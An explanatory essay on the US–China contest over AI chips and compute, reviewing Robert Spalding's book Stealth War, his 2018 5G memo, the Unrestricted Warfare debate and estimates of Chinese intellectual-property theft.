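# Stealth War and the US–China Competition over Advanced Technology

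## What the United States and China are competing over

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies, and since the late 2010s each government has treated the other's progress in advanced technology as a matter of national security. They compete over telecoms equipment, batteries and drones, among other technologies, but since 2022 their sharpest disputes have concerned artificial intelligence (AI) and the computer chips it runs on. *Stealth War* (2019), by Robert Spalding, a retired US Air Force brigadier general, covers the wider contest and argues that China has long been fighting the United States by economic and technological means while American leaders ignored it. The US government has responded mainly with export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers. The Chinese government has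 spent heavily on domestic production of what its firms can no longer freely buy.

### Compute, training and the frontier

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, has about 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). To train a model, engineers start with random weights, have the model predict the next piece of a text, measure the error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this over trillions of words, then move on to exercises in coding, mathematics and the use of software tools. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a model means passing a user's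 question through the finished weights, once for each fragment of the answer. This costs little per question, but the total cost grows with the number of users and continues for as long as the model is in use.

Training and running AI models both require compute, or processing capacity. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the US company Nvidia released in 2022. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, so a group of weaker chips with the same total will often do less useful work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the computing power behind notable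 models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that multiplies it more than a hundredfold in four years.

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At the mild end, laboratories have for years used AI to write code and tune chips. The firm judges that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may be able to soon. If that happens, a small lead might grow into a large one very quickly, and that possibility explains much of the urgency in the policy debate.

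### The chain from chip design to user

No country makes frontier AI by itself. Production depends on a chain of specialised firms, and companies from the United States or allied countries lead at nearly every stage.

Chip design comes first. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter and so a rough guide, put Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors at over 80 per cent in early 2026. Its American rivals include AMD, which sells competing chips, and Google, which designs its own. China's leading designer is Huawei, better known abroad for phones and telecoms equipment, whose AI processors are called Ascend.

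Making a chip requires specialized tools. Factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it, and the Dutch government has never licensed their export to China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects a chip's layers.

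Nvidia, like most chip designers, has its chips made by a foundry, a factory that manufactures other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which cites the market-research firm TrendForce. South Korea's Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's largest foundry, SMIC, 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those shares include cheap chips for cars and appliances, so they overstate SMIC's position in AI. Stanford HAI found that almost all the compute behind notable AI models comes through one foundry in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes Huawei as stuck with manufacturing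 processes of the 5 to 7 nanometre class. TSMC has moved on to 2 nanometres (smaller numbers mean denser circuits).

An AI processor also stands idle if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips right beside the processor. Three firms dominate the business. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix of South Korea 50 per cent of second-quarter revenue, Samsung 33 and Micron of the United States 18, though these figures add up to 101. Shaik's *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (2026) attributes the Samsung figure to Counterpoint Research. High-bandwidth memory is probably China's greatest weakness after the tools. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reports that no Chinese maker yet produces it in volume and that Huawei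 ships its own without naming a source.

Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. The two estimates are not directly comparable because they cover different dates and count different things. The American laboratories mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gets it chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from Google and Amazon. China does build large data centres with its own chips. One is Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which draws 170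 megawatts for computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly 0.4 per cent of the world total for May.

As of early December 2026, the strongest public AI models are American: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best Chinese models trail them by some months, though the gap varies with the date and the test. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Hangzhou laboratory DeepSeek, in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) estimates that K3 cut the lag of the best openly available models from more than a year to about four months.

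Its successor, K3.1 Pro, got closer still for a few weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) records that the model took fourth place on its release in October, with 55 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, a blend of ten tests. Franzen noted that this put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then about a month old. By 4 December, with newer American models out, it was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the mix of tests, so scores from different months are not fully comparable.

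Users are the last link in the chain, and the leading companies differ by country. OpenAI counted about 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, but it does not offer the service in China, where apps such as ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen compete for the home market. Many Chinese laboratories reach foreign users by publishing their models' weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run the models. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, describes dozens of such models built on "good enough" technology. Low prices also help. Moonshot priced K3 well below the premium American models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

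### Why the same technology serves commerce and war

Officials call AI chips dual-use goods because they have both civilian and military uses. The same processors can train a shopping assistant or a model that sorts drone footage or plans an air raid. Unlike with a missile, a licensing officer cannot tell what a chip will be used for by examining the hardware.

With models the two uses can sit inside a single skill. A model that is good at finding faults in code helps a company mend its own systems and helps an intruder break into somebody else's. That is why the UK's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, a commercial product, on how well it could write exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a way in. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models at such work. The US Treasury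 secretary, Scott Bessent, takes a darker view of Chinese models in general. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he says that attackers already use "dangerous" ones. (He and his colleagues say "super intelligence", or SI, where most people say AI.)

Advanced chips have both civilian and military uses. Civilian customers pay for most of the research behind each new generation, so a government that blocks sales to hold back a foreign army also takes money from the firms its own army depends on.

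### How technology crosses a border

Technology transfer is the movement of know-how from one country or firm to another. Some routes are legal, some are crimes, and the legality of a few depends on the rules in force at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that nobody may send controlled US items to without a licence.

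- Sale: Chinese firms may buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, and Bessent, in the AsiaOne story, calls it the most advanced chip open to them.
- Investment: the Chinese car-parts group Wanxiang bought A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery maker, in 2013.
- Joint venture: General Motors has built cars in Shanghai with the state-owned company SAIC since the late 1990s.
- Forced technology transfer, know-how handed over as a condition of access to a market: until 2018 Chinese rules let foreign carmakers build there only with a local partner, and critics say that the partner's price was often the technology.
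- Study: Qian Xuesen trained at MIT and Caltech, went back to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.
- Open publication: Moonshot's published weights are as easy to download in California as in Beijing.
- Theft: in 2018 an American jury convicted the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel of stealing software from its US supplier, American Superconductor.
- Diversion, controlled goods reaching a forbidden buyer through a third party or country: in November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a Singapore firm that, as Rhodium Group recounts, US officials were investigating for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.
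- Remote access, renting the use of chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them: Chinese AI developers did this with American chips through a loophole that BIS moved to close the same month.
- Distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another: Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories for customers, accuses them of it, while Moonshot, as 佘 reports, puts K3's gains down to its own design work.

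### A short chronology

- December 2001: China joins the World Trade Organization, and its exports begin a long boom.
- May 2015: the Chinese government publishes Made in China 2025, a plan to lead in ten industries and to rely less on foreign suppliers, including suppliers of chips.
- July 2018: President Donald Trump puts the first of a series of tariffs on Chinese goods, citing theft and forced transfer of American technology.
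- May 2019: BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List.
- October 2019: Spalding publishes *Stealth War*.
- October 2022: BIS restricts the export to China of advanced chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, and of the tools for making them.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and demand for such chips soars.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a cheap and capable model, and investors knock almost 600 billion dollars off Nvidia's value in a day.
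- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3, which ties OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking that Axios cites.
- September 2026: Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, meet in Washington and agree to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- November 2026: the two meet again in Shenzhen and agree, by Bessent's account, that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but they leave the quarrel over chips unsettled, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports, with a trade truce due to run out on 10 January 2027.

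## What Spalding argues in Stealth War

Robert Spalding finished writing *Stealth War* in April 2019, a month before BIS put Huawei on the Entity List and more than three years before it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The book therefore gives telecoms more attention than any other technology and discusses AI mainly as a use for the data that phone networks collect. Washington has since adopted some of his remedies, most visibly by keeping Huawei out of American networks. His larger claim, that Chinese policy in trade, science and diplomacy amounts to one campaign of war, is still disputed.

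### From bomber pilot to White House planner

Spalding, born in 1966, wanted to fly after he saw *Top Gun*, and joined the Air Force when the Navy would not take him. He flew the B-52 bomber and then the B-2, a stealth bomber whose shape hides it from radar and which inspired the book's title. In a talk also called *Stealth War*, Spalding (2021) recalled that he was planning to leave the service when a scholarship for officers took him to Shanghai. He lived there from 2002 to 2004, studied economics in Mandarin, and liked the country so much that he told his wife they should come back when he retired.

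Spalding later earned a doctorate in economics and mathematics and commanded the group that flies the B-2. In 2014 he became an adviser on China to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer. He was defence attaché in Beijing from December 2016 to May 2017, then senior director for strategic planning at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president. His biographies describe him as the chief architect of the National Security Strategy of December 2017, though other accounts more often name his colleague Nadia Schadlow as its main author. He retired as a brigadier general in 2018.

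Spalding's view of China changed while he worked at the Pentagon. An investor who had run a billion-dollar fund in China before pulling out around 2012 or 2013 sent him a briefing compiled by auditors. It described attacks on American companies of every size, all connected to technology or market share that the Chinese Communist Party wanted. Spalding took it to Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear weapons. The commanders were shocked, but their staff were sceptical. After the briefing was rewritten, four-star officers across the services accepted its findings but did not think the problem was theirs to deal with. He tried the Commerce, Treasury and Justice departments and the FBI, and says he found nobody working on the problem. The law limits what intelligence agencies may collect inside the United States, and private companies held most of the evidence.

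A list of attacks on firms in favoured industries is decent evidence that many Chinese actors shared a motive, but it can't show who, if anyone, directed them. Spalding's argument has the same gap at other points.

Spalding also has a financial interest in secure networks, one of the remedies he recommends. He runs SEMPRE, which makes communications equipment that can survive the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and he names the Defense Department as one of its big customers. But he was recommending secure networks inside the government before he founded the company, and the case for them doesn't depend on who sells them.

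### The argument, step by step

Spalding begins *Stealth War* by arguing that China's rulers see free speech and freedom of religion as threats to their power, and the US Constitution as perhaps the worst threat of all. His main evidence, which appears in *China's Stealth War*, an extract from the book published by Luckbox, is Document No. 9, a circular that the Party's central office sent to officials in 2013 and that later leaked. It condemns the promotion of "Western Constitutional Democracy" as an attempt to undermine the leadership. The circular is genuine, and it proves that the Party fears these ideas. But the Party was telling officials which ideas to keep out of Chinese newspapers and classrooms. To show that it also wants to take free speech away from Americans, Spalding needs cases of Chinese pressure inside the United States.

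Spalding has some evidence that China interferes with Americans' speech. The hotel chain Marriott dismissed a low-paid employee, Roy Jones, in 2018 after he liked a tweet about Tibet and the Chinese authorities complained. In his talk, Spalding added the case of Daryl Morey, the general manager of a basketball team, who nearly lost his job in 2019 over a tweet supporting protesters in Hong Kong. In both cases the Chinese side used access to its market to punish speech about China, which is a real intrusion but a narrower aim than abolishing American liberties.

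The next step is the claim that the Party fights without force. Its leaders, Spalding (2024) told a committee of the House of Representatives, built their method on a study of how the Soviet Union lost the first Cold War. In 2021 he put a number on the lesson. The Soviets spent upwards of 40 per cent of their output on the military (most Western estimates ran well below half of that), while China officially keeps to under 2 per cent and lets the economy grow instead. War in this century, he writes, is about "ones and zeros and dollars and cents". He names six fronts:

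- Economy: theft, counterfeiting, a managed exchange rate, and rules that make it hard for foreign investors to take their profits out of China. He also blames trade with China for the loss of 3.4 million American jobs between 2001 and 2017. The best-known academic estimate, for 1999 to 2011, is 2 to 2.4 million.
- Military: American dependence on Chinese suppliers, while China builds cheap missiles that could wreck most US forces in the region within minutes.
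- Diplomacy: pressure on American officials to keep quiet. At the Pentagon he was alarmed to find US diplomats using the Party's own talking points.
- Technology: the acquisition of know-how without the cost of developing it, and the bid to build the world's mobile networks.
- Education: Chinese grants and tuition fees, the recruitment of scientists, and the Confucius Institutes, language centres on foreign campuses that Beijing paid for.
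- Infrastructure: control of shipping, and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad, which he has also described as an outlet for the country's surplus young men.

Some of these activities are crimes and others are ordinary commerce. Spalding calls them all war because he adopts the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's view of war as politics by other means, but drops the requirement of violence. By that definition the United States has also fought many stealth wars, including the Reagan administration's squeeze on Soviet oil revenue, which Spalding admires and wants Washington to learn from. The definition helps him explain why a Pentagon trained to think about bombs overlooked a threat to its suppliers. It is less useful for deciding which Chinese activities to stop, because it puts a student's tuition fee in the same category as a stolen engine design.

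Spalding blames money for America's failure to resist. He says that Republican and Democratic elites alike "have missed the signs—or are complicit", and that executives whose pay follows quarterly profits are easy to pressure. One chapter is called "capitalist magical thinking", his name for the belief that trade with China takes place in a free market. He regards finance as the worst offender. In 2021 he said that Wall Street controls both the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and cited as proof that the heads of both under Trump had come from Goldman Sachs. Steven Mnuchin at the Treasury had, but Jay Clayton at the SEC was a corporate lawyer whose clients had included Goldman.

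If profits had kept the elite silent about China, the tariffs of 2018 and Joe Biden's decision to keep them would be hard to explain. Spalding conceded this in 2021 when an interviewer raised it. He thought that Trump had sensed the problem personally and that the permanent bureaucracy had since recognized it, while companies continued to push the other way. That account describes an ordinary lobbying contest, which the China hawks have often won, and it is more believable than one in which the elite failed to notice the problem.

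### What he wants done

Spalding wants the United States to close the gaps that its openness leaves. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Book Review*, *Stealth War* recommends wider bans on Chinese 5G equipment and more isolated, secure networks for the Defense Department. He also wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American investors, and says he tried without success to persuade the Treasury and the SEC to do so. Trump himself eventually intervened to keep a federal pension fund from investing in Chinese arms makers. Spalding would rebuild the Cold War system of broadcasting to foreign publics, which he thinks is the only way to go on the offensive. He would also tie India and other Asian partners to the United States through trade as well as arms. He complained that Americans pour their money into China and then expect the Indians to be strong military allies.

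Spalding told Kuo (2020), in *'Stealth War'*, an interview for *The Diplomat*, that military funding should move into infrastructure, manufacturing, science and education. The proposal is surprising from a general, but it follows from his premises, because if the war is economic, a factory or a laboratory may do more for national defence than another bomber.

He also gave Kuo three scenarios. In the first, democracies separate from authoritarian systems and grow faster as a result. In the second, Chinese technology companies merge with American ones and then dominate them. In the third, the two systems stay entangled, with constant disputes over trade and finance. The third is the closest to what has happened, including a trade truce that both sides keep having to renew. Spalding's preference has since hardened, and by 2024 he was asking Congress to "completely separate the institutions of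 the free world" from the Party's influence.

The Soviet precedent is a poor guide to an economic separation from China. Moscow earned its foreign currency mainly from oil, as Spalding notes, and the West could do without most of what it sold. China, in his words, has "essentially the supply chain of the world", so an abrupt separation would also hurt the side that began it.

### Four technology examples

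Spalding bases his case about technology on 5G, stolen data, Chinese parts in American weapons, and American funding of Chinese weapons. 5G led to a political dispute that needs a long account. The other three topics are easier to check.

Spalding argues that Chinese hackers have gathered Americans' credit scores, health records and shopping data. The Journal of Cyber Policy notes that he interprets this in light of China's use of surveillance and AI on its own population. He was right about credit data. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers with stealing the records of about 145 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. The shopping example is weaker, because investigators traced the famous 2013 breach at the retailer Target to criminals in eastern Europe.

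Spalding's best example is the American military's dependence on Chinese parts, such as components in the F-35 fighter. *China is winning its stealth war against the US*, the Washington Examiner's review of the book, adds propellant for Hellfire missiles and lanthanum for the glass in night-vision goggles, and reports his conclusion that the United States could never fight a ground war with China. That conclusion goes far beyond the evidence, since stockpiles and substitutes exist for many such parts. But the dependence is real. The Pentagon stopped taking delivery of F-35s for about a month in 2022 after it learned that a magnet in the aircraft contained Chinese alloy, and in 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which are used in products from cars to missiles. Spalding had been discussing rare earths in interviews since 2019. The dependence can be explained without a secret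 campaign, because Chinese suppliers, some with state help, charged less and American buyers chose the lower prices.

Spalding's evidence on capital is weaker. He cites a Chinese bond issue of about a billion dollars, which he sees as a disguised way to get Americans and other foreigners to pay for a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. Foreign buyers may well have helped to fund a shipyard. But China saves more than two-fifths of its national income, lends more abroad than it borrows, and had an official defence budget of over 170 billion dollars in 2019, so it could have built the carrier without American investors.

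### The 5G memo

Fifth-generation mobile networks, or 5G, carry more data than earlier networks and can connect far more devices at once, including cars, cameras and factory machines. By the late 2010s, the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE had become leading suppliers of the equipment, and the United States no longer had a large manufacturer of its own. At the NSC, Spalding wrote a memo and a slide deck on how to respond.

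Axios published the documents' contents on 28 January 2018, after officials had presented them to other agencies. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the documents called for a single nationwide 5G network within three years and gave two options for building it. Under the first, the federal government would pay for and build the network, then rent capacity to carriers such as AT&T and Verizon. Under the second, the carriers would build their own competing networks, which Spalding wrote would disrupt the industry less but might take longer and cost more. A person familiar with the drafting told Axios that the second was not a real option, because only one centralised network would protect the country.

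The plan had many parts. Meyer (2018), in *Here’s What You Need To Know About That ‘Nationalized 5G’ Proposal*, lists most of them:

- China reserved up to 70 per cent of its home market for Huawei and ZTE, so the United States should rebuild its own telecoms manufacturing within the same three years.
- Security would come first, and the network would allow no anonymous users.
- Rural customers, about 80 per cent of whom would get fast connections, would provide a steady income while officials worked out how to pay for the rest.
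- Friendly countries could join, which would make the network a democratic answer to the Belt and Road.

Axios adds that Washington would set one national process for installing the equipment, overriding states and cities. Spalding compared the plan to Eisenhower's interstate highways and used a picture of a medieval walled city to represent the existing networks.

AI was part of the justification even then. China was slowly winning the "algorithm battles", Spalding wrote, and failure to build the network would leave the United States at a permanent disadvantage. He reasoned that whoever carries the traffic of a billion devices can collect it, and whoever collects the most can train the best models. In his view, China had an extra advantage because its officials faced no privacy rules. Reporters at Axios couldn't see what AI had to do with a mobile network, and later events have mostly supported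 their doubts. Today's leading models learned first from public text, and the input that governments compete for is compute. The United States never built Spalding's network, and the strongest public models are still American. His reasoning holds up better for face recognition and other systems that rely on surveillance data, which he had seen in use in Beijing restaurants.

Almost everyone attacked the plan. Ajit Pai, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, called it a costly distraction, and Greg Walden, the Republican chairman of the House committee responsible for telecoms, protested that "We're not Venezuela". White House officials said within a day that the document was out of date. The experts whom Meyer consulted were more sympathetic to the plan's concerns than to its solution. Joe Madden, a market analyst, thought it reasonable to worry about back doors in equipment from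 an unfriendly country. Dean Bubley, another analyst, expected national coverage to take more than a decade, and said the plan left out the airwaves that work indoors, so phones would keep switching to ordinary networks. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, objected that the network would have to join the ordinary internet and so would be no safer than what existed. He did see some sense in state control, because officials could insist on taking suppliers' equipment apart to look for flaws and could reserve the network for essential use in an emergency. State control would also make surveillance much easier.

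Within days Spalding had left the White House. Axios, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that his secondment from the Air Force had not been renewed, that nobody had implicated him in the leak, and that he had learned he was leaving before the memo came out. Officials said that his advocacy had gone beyond his role. The Hudson Institute (2020), a think-tank where he became a senior fellow, published a defence of him arguing that he lost his job because of false headlines about nationalisation. Spalding blames the telecoms companies. He said in 2021 that they were behind the leak, and in 2025 that they wanted him out because he was pressing them to harden their networks and remove Huawei. If the *Post* had its dates right, the leak can't have caused his departure, but the companies' hostility might have, since he had been pushing the idea for some time.

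The other dispute is over whether Spalding proposed nationalisation at all. The Hudson Institute says there was never such a scheme. A year after the leak, Spalding said in an interview that the plan hadn't called for the government to build the network, as reported in *‘Mayhem and Mass Surveillance’ Ahead if China Dominates 5G Networks* (2019), a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune. But the leaked memo recommended that the government build the network and rent it out. The likely explanation is that the leaked text was an old draft, and a newer one took no position on who should build or own the network. Axios reported this at the time, but most of the coverage left it out. Spalding's denial is therefore accurate only for the later draft. Even the old draft covered only one part of the airwaves and left the rest to private firms, though the headlines made it sound like a takeover of the whole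 industry.

He tried again in January 2019, after retiring, with a second memo. He kept the three-year target and proposed a network that would monitor the devices on it and isolate any that an adversary had infected. He said a private company with enough airwaves could build it. Spalding argued that subsidised Chinese suppliers would drive out all the others and that China could then "weaponize cities", for example by making self-driving cars run people over.

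By the end of 2020, within Spalding's original three years, AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile all offered 5G across most of the country without a state network. Much of it was hardly faster than 4G, and the United States still had no big manufacturer of 5G equipment. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the largest US carriers. Spalding had warned for years that the networks were too weak, but his ban on Chinese suppliers would not have kept the hackers out. They got in largely through flaws in American-made equipment, in networks that had little or no Huawei gear.

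### Does Unrestricted Warfare reveal a plan?

Spalding relies on *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), by Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, senior colonels in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to show that all this forms one design. Qiao and Wang had studied the American victory over Iraq in 1991 and wanted to know how a weaker country could beat a stronger one. They proposed combining military force with whatever else might work, including hacking, financial attack, propaganda and the manipulation of law. Many of their models were foreign, among them the speculator George Soros and Osama bin Laden.

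Spalding treats *Unrestricted Warfare* as a strategy that China has followed ever since. His second book, *War Without Rules* (2022), consists of long excerpts from it with his commentary. A review in The American Spectator, *Is Unrestricted Warfare the New Chinese Art of War?*, quotes him calling it "the key to decoding China’s master plan for world domination". He infers that the book was China's plan from its resemblance to what China did later, since serving officers listed the methods, an army press published the list, and China has since used many of them.

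Josh Baughman, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, rejects this reading in *Unrestricted Warfare is Not China's Master Plan*. *Unrestricted Warfare* owes part of its reputation to the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, which foreign publishers added. American reviewers often quote the line "the first rule of unrestricted warfare is that there are no rules", but it comes from a newspaper interview Qiao gave after publication. Qiao was a novelist as well as an officer, and the army's literature and arts press published the book. Readers who want Chinese military doctrine usually go to *The Science of Military Strategy*, which the PLA's academies write and revise.

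Scholars had made similar objections to another book, *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015), in which Michael Pillsbury, later an adviser to Trump, describes a secret Chinese plan to replace the United States. Pillsbury once took Spalding to visit the Party's headquarters in Beijing. Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst and no apologist for Beijing, criticised Pillsbury in *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception* (2015) for relying on vague evidence and using it carelessly. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon* objected to finding a modern plan in texts about the Warring States, a period that ended in 221 BC.

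Alastair Iain Johnston, who teaches Chinese foreign policy at Harvard, challenges a premise that Pillsbury and Spalding share (Johnston 2019). He examines the common claim that engagement failed because China turned against the liberal world order. He argues that there are several international orders, on trade, arms, human rights and so on, and that China supports some and resists others. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for a single hostile purpose. His article doesn't discuss *Unrestricted Warfare*, and a defender of Spalding could reply that a government may support the trade rules because it profits from bending them.

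The best reply to the sceptics accepts that *Unrestricted Warfare* is not a master plan but still takes the book seriously. Small Wars Journal's *Peaceful Rise through Unrestricted Warfare* (2010) agrees that the subtitle is wrong, since the colonels wanted unlimited means for limited ends and warned readers, "Do not pursue objectives which are unrestricted in time and space." But the article also says it is a mistake to dismiss the book as merely an intellectual exercise. StrategyPage's *Weaponizing Everything, Including Lawyers and Balloons* makes a similar argument more heatedly, describing the book as a guide for China's leaders rather than a step-by-step plan. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies listed unrestricted warfare among the methods the PLA has proposed, in a 2020 assessment quoted in another Small Wars Journal article. The PLA didn't disown the colonels either. Qiao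 rose to major general, lectured on state television and brought out an updated edition.

This version is plausible, but it doesn't give Spalding the proof of intent that he most wanted from the book. China's official policies are better evidence for him. In 2003 the PLA wrote the "three warfares" (public opinion, psychological and legal) into its rules for political work. Made in China 2025 named the industries in which the state meant to lead. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, though Spalding overstates it when he says that every citizen is by law a sort of spy. These policies support the argument that Beijing uses commerce for strategic ends, without relying on the two colonels. They don't include the goal that Spalding adds, the destruction of the American republic.

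### From 5G to AI

Spalding has extended the argument to AI, at first in passing. In 2020 he told Kuo that the Party uses AI, along with payment systems, social media and online shopping, to build incentives that slowly reward the behaviour it wants. The following year he said that China meant to be the Saudi Arabia of data, because data drives AI. In 2022, the year of *War Without Rules*, he discussed data, AI and a new age of war in a television interview, NTD's *To Fix the China Threat, Cut the CCP Off Entirely* (2022). As head of the company SEMPRE, he presents secure 5G as the way to let soldiers use AI and autonomous machines in remote places, in ExecutiveBiz's *CEO of SEMPRE Rob Spalding Stresses Importance of 5G at the Edge*.

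Spalding gives the fullest statement of this argument in an August 2025 interview with the *Epoch Times*, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Cyber Loopholes, Rare Earth Metals and Cognitive Warfare* (2025). He says the colonels' ideas had to wait for the iPhone and 4G, which let an enemy learn what each person likes, feed it back to them, and gradually change their attitudes. In his account, TikTok was the next stage, and AI is now joining it. He calls this cognitive warfare and considers it the main form of war today. So he worries most about AI that decides what people see on their phones. This is a separate problem from controlling the most capable models, which is Washington's current concern.

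His host asked for evidence that the Party uses TikTok in this way. Spalding named a YouTuber who used to live in China and shows how the Party inserts its messages, then cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how people can pick up prejudices without noticing. The YouTuber's account is an anecdote, and Kahneman's work shows that such influence is possible, which few people doubt, but not that it has happened.

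Spalding defended his way of reasoning in the same interview. He said his time in China taught him not to look for a "smoking gun", because the Party guards its secrets too well. Instead, he draws conclusions from the Party's interests and from what happens. He gave the example of an Nvidia processor that Washington had barred from sale to China. Washington relented in July 2025, and shipments of rare-earth magnets resumed. Spalding believed Beijing had forced this trade. Asked whether he knew that, he replied "Not as a fact". He had good grounds, since the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said publicly the month before that the chips were part of the deal over magnets.

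The method can lead to a wrong conclusion as easily as a right one. In June 2021, Spalding's host mentioned a retired general who expected war with China within five years, and Spalding tended to agree. He reasoned that Xi believed his forces were ready and that a country that builds that many missiles has to use them. By the end of those five years, in June 2026, China had not attacked Taiwan.

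## How much China gained from theft, investment and forced transfer

Spalding claims that China acquired much of its technology without paying to develop it. Few people doubt that Chinese firms and agencies have stolen American know-how, but there is disagreement about how much they stole and how much of China's rise it explains. Most of the well-known figures measure American losses, which are a poor guide to China's gains. A thief may ruin a company by taking a design he can't build, or profit from one whose owner never notices the theft. The more careful research measures gains, but only in a few industries.

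### The 600-billion-dollar estimate

The most quoted figure comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private bipartisan group chaired by Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to Beijing. Conversable Economist's *U.S. Intellectual Property and China* (2013) recounts that in 2013 the Commission estimated that the yearly loss was comparable to all American exports to Asia, then about 320 billion dollars, and blamed China for about 70 per cent of the theft. The IP Commission (2017) later published an estimate that readers can check, which covers offenders of every nationality and is in billions of dollars for 2015.

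| Kind of theft | Low | High | How the Commission reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit goods | 29 | 41 | A fifth of the estimated trade in fakes, on the view that most buyers would not have paid for the real thing |
| Pirated software | 18 | 18 | 0.1 per cent of American GDP |
| Trade secrets | 180 | 540 | 1 to 3 per cent of American GDP |

These add up to roughly the 225 and 600 billion dollars that the Commission announced. Trade secret theft makes up four-fifths of the lower total and nine-tenths of the higher one, but no one measured these losses directly. The Commission took its rates of 1 and 3 per cent from a 2014 study by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers and CREATe, a group that advises companies on protecting their secrets. Passman (2014), who ran CREATe, told a Senate committee that the team had inferred the cost of stolen secrets from the cost of fraud, corruption,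 copyright theft and black markets.

Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021), in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, reject the method of estimating losses by comparison with other illicit activities. The team that made the estimate had eight such activities to choose from and picked the four whose costs fell between 1 and 3 per cent of GDP. Drug trafficking and trade secret theft have little in common except that both are illegal. At the top of the range, thieves would also take more each year than the United States spends on research and development, which is about 2.5 per cent of GDP. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a good secret is worth more than it cost to develop. Court awards are a stronger objection. Judges and juries award victims about 100 million dollars a year, so if the Commission were right, companies would be letting more than 99.9 per cent of the theft go without redress.

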